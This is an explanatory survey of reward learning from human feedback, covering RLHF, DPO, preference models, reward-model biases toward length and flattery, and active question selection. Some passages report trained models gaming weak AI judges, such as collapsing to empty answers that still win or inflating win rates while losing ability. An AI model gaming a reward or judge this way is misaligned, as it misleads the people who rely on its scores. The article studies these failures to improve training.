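# Tools that help AI models learn what people want, and the evidence that they work

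## What the learner must infer from human signals

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model infers what people want from their choices, examples or comments. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the objective. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question or a well-cleaned table, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. Reward learning was central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model, and is still a common stage in training chat assistants.

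The model in training is the *learner*, and the person whose signals train it is the *teacher*. The *intended objective* is whatever the teacher wants the learner to pursue. The learner must infer this objective from the signals alone, and several objectives usually fit the same signals equally well. Researchers have proposed many tools to help the learner identify the intended one, including software that picks more informative questions, forms that collect reasons along with choices, training for teachers, and displays of what the model has learned so far.

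### From comparisons to a reward

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person wants more. A *reward model* estimates that function from human judgments. To build one for language models, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations (good answers written by people). Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make its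 answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

A comparison carries no number, so the learner needs some assumption that links rewards to choices. This assumption is the *preference model*, and nearly everyone uses the same one, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

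If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference in points between two players to predict who wins.

Training then looks for the reward function under which the choices people actually made were most probable. For each label the learner pays a cost, the cross-entropy loss:

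loss = −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 95% chance of being preferred, the loss is about 0.05, compared with about 3 if the chance was 5%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all labels.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning a reward from human comparisons could train large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. As they judged, a reward model was repeatedly refitted to their answers, and the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

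A popular shortcut removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from a known fact about the penalized objective in RLHF. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, q(y) for the probability under the fine-tuned starting model, and β for the strength of the penalty. At the optimum,

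r(y) = β · log(p(y) / q(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The choice rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The resulting loss depends only on p and q, and ordinary supervised training can minimize it. DPO still uses the logistic rule, along with its assumption that one hidden score explains people's choices.

### Why correct labels can teach the wrong objective

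Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the loss and the ranking stay the same too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner seldom needs the exact reward function, since any function that leads to the same best behaviour will do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of signal leave undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data.

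The harmful kind is easy to construct. Suppose a reward model uses two features of an answer, accuracy (1 or 0) and length (1 for long, 0 for short), and computes

r = a × accuracy + b × length

Suppose also that the accurate answer is the longer one in every training pair, so the reward gap is always a + b. One learner could fit this data with a = 3 and b = 0, which rewards only accuracy, and another with a = 0 and b = 3, which rewards only length. Both give the chosen answer a 95% probability of being preferred in every pair, so they have the same loss and make no training errors. But when a short accurate answer is compared with a long wrong one, the first learner gives 95% to the accurate answer and the second gives 95% to the wrong one.

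Ten thousand more labels like the original ones would leave the two hypotheses exactly tied, while one label on the conflicting pair would shift the odds between them by about 20 to 1. Testing on pairs from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because those pairs share the correlation.

Real preference data has a weaker version of this pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one of two answers used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness) and collected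 three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with reward models' preferences (+0.36). The preferences of reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

Correcting for a suspect feature, such as length, can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. An older model picked the concise correct answers only at chance level but often picked the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, made the opposite error and ranked a concise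 wrong answer above a long correct one. People also sometimes want longer answers. In one experiment cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing the training data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A blanket rule about length therefore can't replace finding out what the person giving feedback was responding to.

Ordinary labels can determine how a reward model ranks familiar answers but leave its ranking of new ones to chance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out summaries (65.8% ± 0.3 for the smallest size). Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

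In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how the problem affects behaviour. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, generated 52,326 comparisons from that reward, and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one robot on the reward model and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

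| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training examples, so ranking them by closeness to the mouth or by distance moved in that direction gave nearly the same order. The learned reward favoured movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse than a static test suggests, because it searches for high-scoring behaviour and finds it where there was little training data.

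### Ambiguity, noise and a wrong model of choice

A learner can end up with the wrong objective because the data were ambiguous, the judgments were noisy or careless, or the learner's assumptions about how people choose were wrong. Extra labels affect each of these problems differently.

Using a different kind of pair or asking for a different kind of answer helps resolve ambiguity in the data, whereas collecting more of the same data does not, as the length example shows.

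Extra labels help when teachers make random mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out and the learner can allow for them. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, so one mistake on an obvious pair cannot dominate the fit. Liu and colleagues describe other methods that multiply the reward gap by a reliability score for each annotator, so that careful people's answers count for more. Noise can still do disproportionate damage. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect teacher: one who chose probabilistically by the logistic rule, one who gave less weight to the early part of a clip, one who skipped pairs when both were poor, and one who flipped 10% of labels. The probabilistic and skipping teachers produced reward models with test accuracy at least as high as a perfect teacher's,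 but the resulting robots performed much worse.

If a learner makes a wrong assumption about how people choose, more data can make matters worse by making it more certain of a distorted answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss is not fully defined until someone specifies how likely a person is to prefer one option over another. A teacher may judge a clip by the reward it collects (partial return) or by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available (regret), and a learner that assumes the wrong one will misread sincere, careful answers. This distinction mostly disappears for chat models that people judge one answer at a time, but other assumptions remain, such as the idea that all annotators share a single reward function. Flattery can also mislead the learner, because if many people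 favour answers that agree with them, their errors point the same way and will not cancel.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) offers a useful test for this last source of trouble. It calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices made by that model would contain enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. The length example passes because an exhaustive set would include comparisons between short accurate answers and long wrong ones. The problem there comes from which pairs were collected, so it is easier to fix than one that would remain even with exhaustive data.

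### Where a tool can act

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback by features of the person, the interface and the model that learns from it. To evaluate tools, it helps to divide the process a little more finely by following one judgment from start to finish. Tools can intervene at five points, and those at each point would treat the accuracy-and-length problem differently.

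- **The question.** A tool can look for the pair that sets a short accurate answer against a long wrong one. Some do this by information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty once the person has answered.
- **The form of the answer.** The teacher could score accuracy and length separately, or mark the sentence that decided the matter.
- **The person.** Instructions, practice or a fact-checking aid can help a teacher notice that the longer answer is wrong.
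- **The interpretation.** The learner can keep the same labels and change what it assumes about them, for instance by treating quick judgments as less reliable, or by reading a written note that says length is irrelevant.
- **The check afterwards.** Developers can show people what the reward model now favours and let them object before anyone trains on it.

A tool will help little if it addresses the wrong problem. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, training annotators better will not show the learner whether they prefer accuracy or length. Choosing pairs that separate the two will not help if annotators cannot tell which answer is accurate.

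### How to tell whether a tool helped

The most common measure is how often the learner agrees with the person on new cases. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. The result depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a harder test from real human votes by keeping only the cases where the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had learned to prefer longer answers would fail nearly all of them.

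A reward model's accuracy measures how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce.

A stricter measure is performance under a known true reward. The researcher hides the reward, trains the learner on labels alone, and then scores the learner's behaviour with the hidden reward. The table above comes from this design, and ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed its results. However, tasks with a known reward are mostly games and simulators. Nobody knows the true reward for a good conversation, so work on language models often uses a larger reward model instead. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that a substitute trained on the same data may share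 the errors it is supposed to catch.

The other two measures concern how much human input a method needs. One is the number of labels needed to reach a given level of performance. With 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on simulated robots; for Atari games they used 5,500. The other is human time and effort, which can vary from label to label. A tool that halves the number of labels but triples the time each one takes increases total labeling time by half. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, so whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of work.

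Because human answers are slow and expensive to collect, many experiments replace people with a *simulated teacher*, which is either a program that answers from a known reward function or an AI model that acts as judge. Simulated teachers make it easier to repeat an experiment and to vary one factor at a time. They can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for people. If a program generates its choices with the logistic rule and the learner assumes the same rule, the experiment cannot reveal that people choose differently, get tired, or misunderstand the question.

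Christiano and colleagues trained agents on both human and simulated labels, and the gap varied by task. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot, where human labels did better, apparently because the labellers were asked to favour clips where the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In one game, Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Each human result is a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three to five runs. In the field generally, the most realistic results tend to have the least evidence behind them.

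AI judges introduce distortions of their own. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that small language models trained against a weak AI judge often reached win rates above 90% by that judge's measure, while their accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10%.

The last requirement is a fair baseline. Almost any batch of new labels improves a reward model, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether a tool chose good questions. The natural control is a model trained on the same number of labels for randomly chosen pairs. Random selection takes almost no compute and samples cases in the proportions in which they arise, whereas a rule that favors unusual pairs over-represents them.

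Choosing comparison pairs at random is a surprisingly strong baseline. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and found that in some tasks this did worse than random selection. Oh and colleagues also tested against random selection, using DPO on language models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges that included the GPT-5 family. Their method selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It improved win rate little or not at all over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round. Its one clear benefit was that it prevented some of the collapses that the most fragile model suffered under random selection.

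That study tested only one selection rule, and its labels came from AI judges at almost no cost. Using twenty times the computing time to save labels isn't worthwhile when each one costs a fraction of a cent. If each label takes half an hour of a surgeon's time, the computing bill hardly matters, and even a modest saving in labels could be worthwhile.

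## Choosing which question to ask

If a surgeon will judge forty pairs of answers and no more, software can try to make those forty worth the surgeon's time. *Active selection* means choosing questions by how much their answers should teach the learner, estimated before anyone has answered. Most methods run the same loop:

1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions, which records how plausible each one is given the answers so far.
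2. Gather a pool of candidate questions, usually pairs that nobody has judged yet.
3. Score each candidate by how useful its answer is likely to be, and put the top scorer to a person.
4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each reward function by the probability it gave to the answer the person chose, then rescale so that the total is 1.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

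The methods differ mainly in how they store the distribution and how they score the candidates.

### Information gain

Write θ for the parameters of the reward function, q for a question and y for the person's answer. The information gain of q is the mutual information between y and θ:

gain(q) = H(y | q) − average over θ of H(y | q, θ)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. If one of two options has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

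The formula takes how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now and subtracts how unpredictable it would be if the learner knew the reward function, since people choose somewhat erratically even when their preferences are fixed. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the reward, which is the only part the learner can learn from.

In the earlier accuracy-and-length problem, the learner gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, that the teacher cares only about accuracy and that the teacher cares only about length. Suppose the reward gap is about 2.2, so that under each hypothesis the teacher has a 90% chance of choosing the answer that hypothesis favours.

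| Pair (first answer against second) | Chance of first, if accuracy matters | Chance of first, if length matters | Entropy now | Entropy if the reward were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long accurate against short inaccurate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 bits |
| Short accurate against long inaccurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 bits |
| Two answers equal in accuracy and length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

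The evenly matched pair shows why unpredictability alone is a poor guide. A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would choose that pair as readily as the useful one, because the answers to both have an entropy of 1 bit. The rule could use every question on evenly matched pairs, where the answers are effectively random.

If the teacher picks the short accurate answer, the probability of the accuracy hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The learner's uncertainty about the two hypotheses falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. A second question of the same kind would add only 0.211 bits, because the learner can now usually guess the answer.

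In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) take this rule from *Asking Easy Questions*, an earlier robotics paper by Bıyık and colleagues, which they credit with showing that the rule needs fewer questions than rival scores. The rule also tends to choose questions that are easier to answer. When a reward function itself predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either option, the person is probably close to indifferent and will find the choice hard. Subtracting the noise steers the learner away from such pairs and towards ones where the person is likely to have a clear answer.

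That benefit depends on the preference model being right. If a teacher who can't check the facts picks the long wrong answer, a learner that assumed a 90% chance of the opposite choice will update strongly towards the wrong hypothesis.

### Keeping a distribution over a neural network

The probabilities of two hypotheses fit in a table, but a neural reward model has thousands or billions of parameters, and a full distribution over them is too large to store or update. Early work on information gain therefore kept to simple reward functions, such as weighted sums of features.

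The usual workaround is to train several networks and treat the spread of their predictions as the learner's uncertainty, as Christiano and colleagues did when they looked for pairs on which their reward models disagreed. Disagreement is a rougher score than information gain. If the score counts only which option each network favors, two networks that predict 51% and 49% for the same option disagree completely, though the answer would provide about 0.0003 bits of information.

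Zhou and Biyik looked for a distribution that takes less computation. Their method first trains the reward network briefly on a small set of labelled pairs and records how its parameters move. It extracts 200 directions from those movements and then lets the parameters change only along them. The learner's belief becomes a bell curve in 200 dimensions, small enough to update after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy readings. Here the object is the set of parameters, and each human choice is a reading. To score a question, the method draws 100 reward models from the bell curve and averages over them in the information-gain formula.

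They compared it with four established ways of representing a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, including robots running, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method learned from 60 questions per task. The new method predicted held-out choices at least as well as the others and trained about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks, largely because it did not have to revisit old answers. They also tried choosing questions by disagreement and by entropy. Information gain was the only score that worked at least as well as random selection for all five methods.

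Those results have several limitations. A program answered the questions, using the same logistic rule that the learners assumed. The new method also did well with random questions, so part of its advantage came from better updating rather than its choice of questions. No method predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the annotators' differing preferences, which a single bell curve cannot represent. Simulated robots trained on the learned rewards behaved similarly whichever method was used, so a more accurate reward model made little or no difference to their final behaviour. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

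### When the learner is confident and wrong

Information gain is calculated from the learner's own uncertainty, so a learner that is confident in a wrong hypothesis will undervalue the question that would correct it. Suppose misleading examples have left it 99% confident in the length hypothesis. The gain from asking someone to choose between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one then drops from 0.531 bits to about 0.025, and almost any other open question will look more useful.

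*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from a bystander. The robot will still infer a weight for that distance from the demonstrations, and the weight may be badly wrong.

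Their method first sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those the person left underspecified, and those that don't matter. It does this with an earlier technique that uses the variance in the demonstrations to spot underspecified features and a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. The method then revises the robot's starting beliefs by keeping what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, erasing what they seemed to show about the underspecified ones, and pushing the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Finally, it uses ordinary information gain to choose which pairs to ask about. Since the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the underspecified features, the most informative pairs are the ones that differ in them.

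The baseline was demanding because it used the same information-gain rule, but started from the uncorrected beliefs. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, the corrected version obtained 13.0% more true reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a single set-up.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions. In half the conditions, a short explanation told participants which feature the robot was unsure about. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants found questions with explanations easier and reported less mental workload, but when they ranked the conditions, they did not significantly prefer the ones with explanations.

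The study favoured the method in two ways. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, whereas in the simulations an imperfect diagnosis had sometimes set the robot back early on. They also told participants which four objectives to pursue. That gave the researchers a true reward to score against, but participants were passing on assigned goals rather than discovering or expressing their own.

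The explanations also have a drawback. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the learned reward improved early on with explained questions and then got worse. A teacher who considers only the distance from the bystander gives no information about how to weigh it against the distance from the laptop. One participant was similarly unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

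### Optimal design and its critics

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a language model: which experiments to run when each one costs money. Their answer, optimal design, skips the list of hypotheses and works with the precision of the estimated parameters. Liu and colleagues show how it carries over to comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, let Δ be the difference between the two answers' features and p the predicted chance that the first one wins. The question then contributes

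I(q) = p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ

to the *Fisher information matrix*, a running account of how precisely the data fix the parameters. A question contributes most when the two answers differ a lot in their features and yet the outcome is hard to call. The popular *D-optimal* criterion picks questions that make the determinant of the summed matrix as large as possible, which shrinks the overall region of plausible parameters. A relative, the *G-optimal* criterion, reduces the worst uncertainty about any single pair.

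The criterion identifies the missing comparison in the accuracy-and-length example. When the accurate answer is also the longer one, Δ = (1, 1), and each labeled pair adds a matrix with the same number in every cell, so the determinant stays at zero however many such pairs are labeled. Comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one gives Δ = (1, −1), and adding one label for that pair makes the determinant positive.

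Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria optimize for the wrong goal. Suppose the goal is to predict which answer wins in every pair. The learner has an estimated reward gap for each pair, with a margin of error. D- and G-optimal designs use only the size of the margin. If the estimate is +5 with a margin of 3, the winner is already settled, and further labels on that pair are wasted. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 and a margin of 1 needs labels more, despite its smaller margin, because either answer could still be the winner.

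Their simplest algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

They prove that the difference can be large in an artificial case where each pair depends on its own separate parameter. If there are d pairs, and all are clear except one with a small gap ε, a rule based on margins alone needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

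They tested the algorithm on Anthropic's public collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small, frozen language model turned each answer into numbers, and a linear scorer learned from labels in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, the new rule consistently predicted held-out human choices better than random selection and four other rules, including the two whose signals it combines. One of these, D-optimal selection, started well but stalled, because in this set-up it made no use of the answers it collected. The other, choosing the pairs closest to a tie, started slowly but nearly caught up.

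The scorers also picked the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The new rule beat every alternative on average, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. People had supplied the original labels but answered no new questions for the experiment, so the selection rules could only reveal judgments that had already been collected.

Some of those near-ties may not be worth the effort. In a pair with a reward gap of 0.01, the favoured answer wins 50.25% of the time, and by the same formula the pair could need around 10,000 labels to settle. An error there does the user almost no harm. A rule that counts every misranked pair equally will select such pairs once the easier ones are done, whereas someone training an assistant would care more about the pairs where a mistake does serious harm. Liu and colleagues also raise a doubt about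 optimal design in general, because the formulas approximate the reward model around its current estimate and nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is for deep networks.

### Choosing who answers

The same mathematics can choose the annotator along with the question. With β for the reliability score that multiplies the reward gap for each annotator, the choice rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

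The system then scores every combination of question and annotator and picks the best one.

Suppose two annotators compare the short accurate answer with the long inaccurate one. The careful annotator (β = 1) chooses in line with the true reward 90% of the time, and the hasty annotator (β = 0.5) does so 75% of the time. The careful annotator's choice provides 0.531 bits of information and the hasty annotator's provides 0.189, so the careful annotator is worth hiring for this question at up to about 2.8 times the other's fee.

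Most of these methods treat an annotator's reliability as fixed, although someone may be excellent at judging code and poor at judging medical advice. Liu and colleagues' own proposal, *dual active learning*, lets reliability vary with the type of conversation and uses a D-optimal criterion to choose the conversation and the annotator together. Their survey covers the theory of annotator selection but does not report how many labels it saves in practice.

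The reliability score also carries over the assumption that everyone shares one reward function. If most annotators like detailed answers and one sincerely prefers brief ones, the model can only treat that person's choices as noise. The system will rate them as unreliable and ask them less often, so it will collect less and less evidence of a real difference in taste.

### The contest with random selection

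The most direct test of active selection on language models was unfavorable. Oh and colleagues' method barely improved on random pairs and took about 20 times the computing time. They used an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps producing new answers, a judge compares selected pairs, and training continues on the results. They used 10,000 examples for each of three goals (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following), gave random and active selection the same number of labels, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The judge called DeBERTa is a small, weak reward model. Win rates in the table compare the trained model with its own starting version.

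| Model, judge and goal | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change (%), random | Benchmark change (%), active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver-7B, harmlessness | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
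| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa, instructions | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and goal. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. With judges from the GPT-5 family, however, random selection was ahead in all six combinations. In two of those, the model trained with active selection lost to its starting version slightly more often than it won.

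The Gemma-2B rows show the collapses that active selection sometimes prevented. In one run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, and the empty answers had a win rate above 70%. Active selection avoided such collapses on the harmlessness task, but the protection did not carry over reliably, as the Llama row shows. On general instructions with another judge, Gemma-2B lost about the same amount of ability under both methods.

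Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable pretrained model already produces varied, relevant answers, so a few picked at random include most of what a careful selection would find. That may be right, but their selection rule is very different from information gain. It relies on the model's uncertainty about what to write, which doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty about what people want, and it favors pairs with the widest gap in implied reward, which are the pairs the model already ranks with the most confidence.

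If a model in the accuracy-and-length example gives both features a weight of 1.1, its scores for the long accurate answer and the short inaccurate one differ by 2.2, while its scores for the short accurate answer and the long inaccurate one are equal. A widest-gap rule would choose the first pair, which is uninformative, and skip the second, which would show whether the person values accuracy or length more. The experiment is good evidence against this approach for models of this size, but much weaker evidence about methods that track uncertainty over the reward itself.

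*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes one such method that did beat random pairs. The learner keeps a bell-curve distribution over the roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of its reward model. It draws a reward function from that distribution and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks an opponent, using an adjustable setting that ranges from favoring the opponent whose chances are most uncertain to favoring another strong answer. An AI judge supplied the labels. With 1,400 labels, all five settings tested gave a more accurate reward model than random pairs did, and the best reached 59.7% accuracy against 56.1%. With 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5% against 54.9%.

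This evidence is weaker than it looks. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and every accuracy figure is within 14 points of guessing. The larger experiment was run only once, and its random baseline scored lower than it had with fewer labels. The best setting in that experiment always compared strong answers with each other, while the setting that prioritized uncertainty scored 58.7%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from comparing strong answers, and the uncertainty estimate may have mattered less.

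Cercola and colleagues used few labels and a weak model, and measured how well the reward model predicted choices, whereas Oh and colleagues used stronger models and more training data, and measured the final language model's behaviour. Two other positive results came from conditions closer to Cercola and colleagues'. Zhao and Jun also evaluated the reward model, and trained only a linear layer. Zhou and Biyik asked 60 questions per task, and the advantage they found disappeared once they trained robots on the rewards. Active selection seems to help most when labels are scarce and the learner starts with little knowledge of the objective, and improvements in the reward model may not last through later stages of training. But the studies also differ in their selection rules, and none varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so it is impossible to tell which difference matters most.

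No new human annotators answered the chosen questions in any of the language-model experiments. The most informative pairs tend to be those in which two good qualities conflict. People may take longer to judge these pairs or get them wrong more often, which would reduce any saving from using fewer labels.

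## Choosing the form of the answer

If people can only reply "A" or "B", the model can't learn much from a question, however well software chose it. A person could also rate an answer out of ten, rank several answers, write a better one, edit the one on the screen or mark the sentence that went wrong. These forms of reply differ in how much they can convey, how reliably people produce them and how long they take.

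### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for all of them. It treats any signal c as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick options with a higher reward:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. With two options the formula reduces to the logistic rule, so this is the same reliability score that earlier distinguished careful annotators from hasty ones. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that people settle for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the distributions that fit that description, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing further about the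 person. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

To use the formula, a designer must decide what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option stands for. In a comparison, both options are on the screen. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the learner can treat the switch-off as a preference for the robot standing still over whatever it was about to do.

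| Form of answer | What the person chose from | What the learner can conclude if the person made no error | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers shown | The chosen answer is at least as good as the other | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 possible orders | The order of all six pairs | 4.6 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Ten numbers | The answer's reward lies within a certain band | 3.3 bits |
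| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | It is at least as good as every alternative | About 10 bits for 1,000 alternatives |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The changed version is at least as good as the original and the other possible changes | About 10 bits for 1,000 changes |
| Mark on the worst of eight sentences | The eight sentences | No other sentence is worse | 3 bits |

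The last column follows from the information-gain formula, which subtracts the part of the answer's entropy that comes from noise. With n possible answers, the entropy is at most log₂(n) bits, which it reaches when all n are equally likely, so the gain can't exceed log₂(n). Noise lowers this limit, so a comparison that the person gets right 90% of the time yields at most 0.531 bits. The gain also can't exceed the learner's own uncertainty, which is at most 1 bit if it is choosing between two hypotheses.

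Demonstrations and corrections can reveal a lot about what a person wants because the person chooses from a large set of options that nobody had to list. But the learner has to guess what was in the set. For example, if it assumes that a person could have steered a robot along any path, but the joystick didn't allow tight turns, it will mistake wide turns for a preference.

This guess affects how much a learner can infer from a correction. When someone pushes a moving robot arm aside, the learner can assume that the person chose that push over all other possible pushes, each of which would have changed the rest of the path differently. Or it can conclude only that the new path is better than the old one, which reduces the correction to a single comparison.

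Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A rating of "good" may therefore mean "better than I expected", and the same behaviour could earn a lower rating once the robot has improved and people expect more of it.

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested which form of answer a learner should ask for at each stage of learning. They built eight simulated worlds, each a grid of 25 by 25 coloured cells, in which the reward depended on the colours along a path. A program supplied error-free answers, and after each one the learner discarded every reward function that the answer contradicted. The learner then looked for the question that would leave the smallest set of reward functions. They ran ten rounds for each of 50 true reward functions and measured how much reward the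 learner's paths lost in four worlds it had not trained on.

Demonstrations shrank the set sharply in the first rounds but little after that. Comparisons eventually shrank it further but took more rounds. When the learner could ask for either, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Using both left less ambiguity and lost less reward than demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The scoring favoured demonstrations, though, because the learner scored them by their expected result and comparisons by their worst case.

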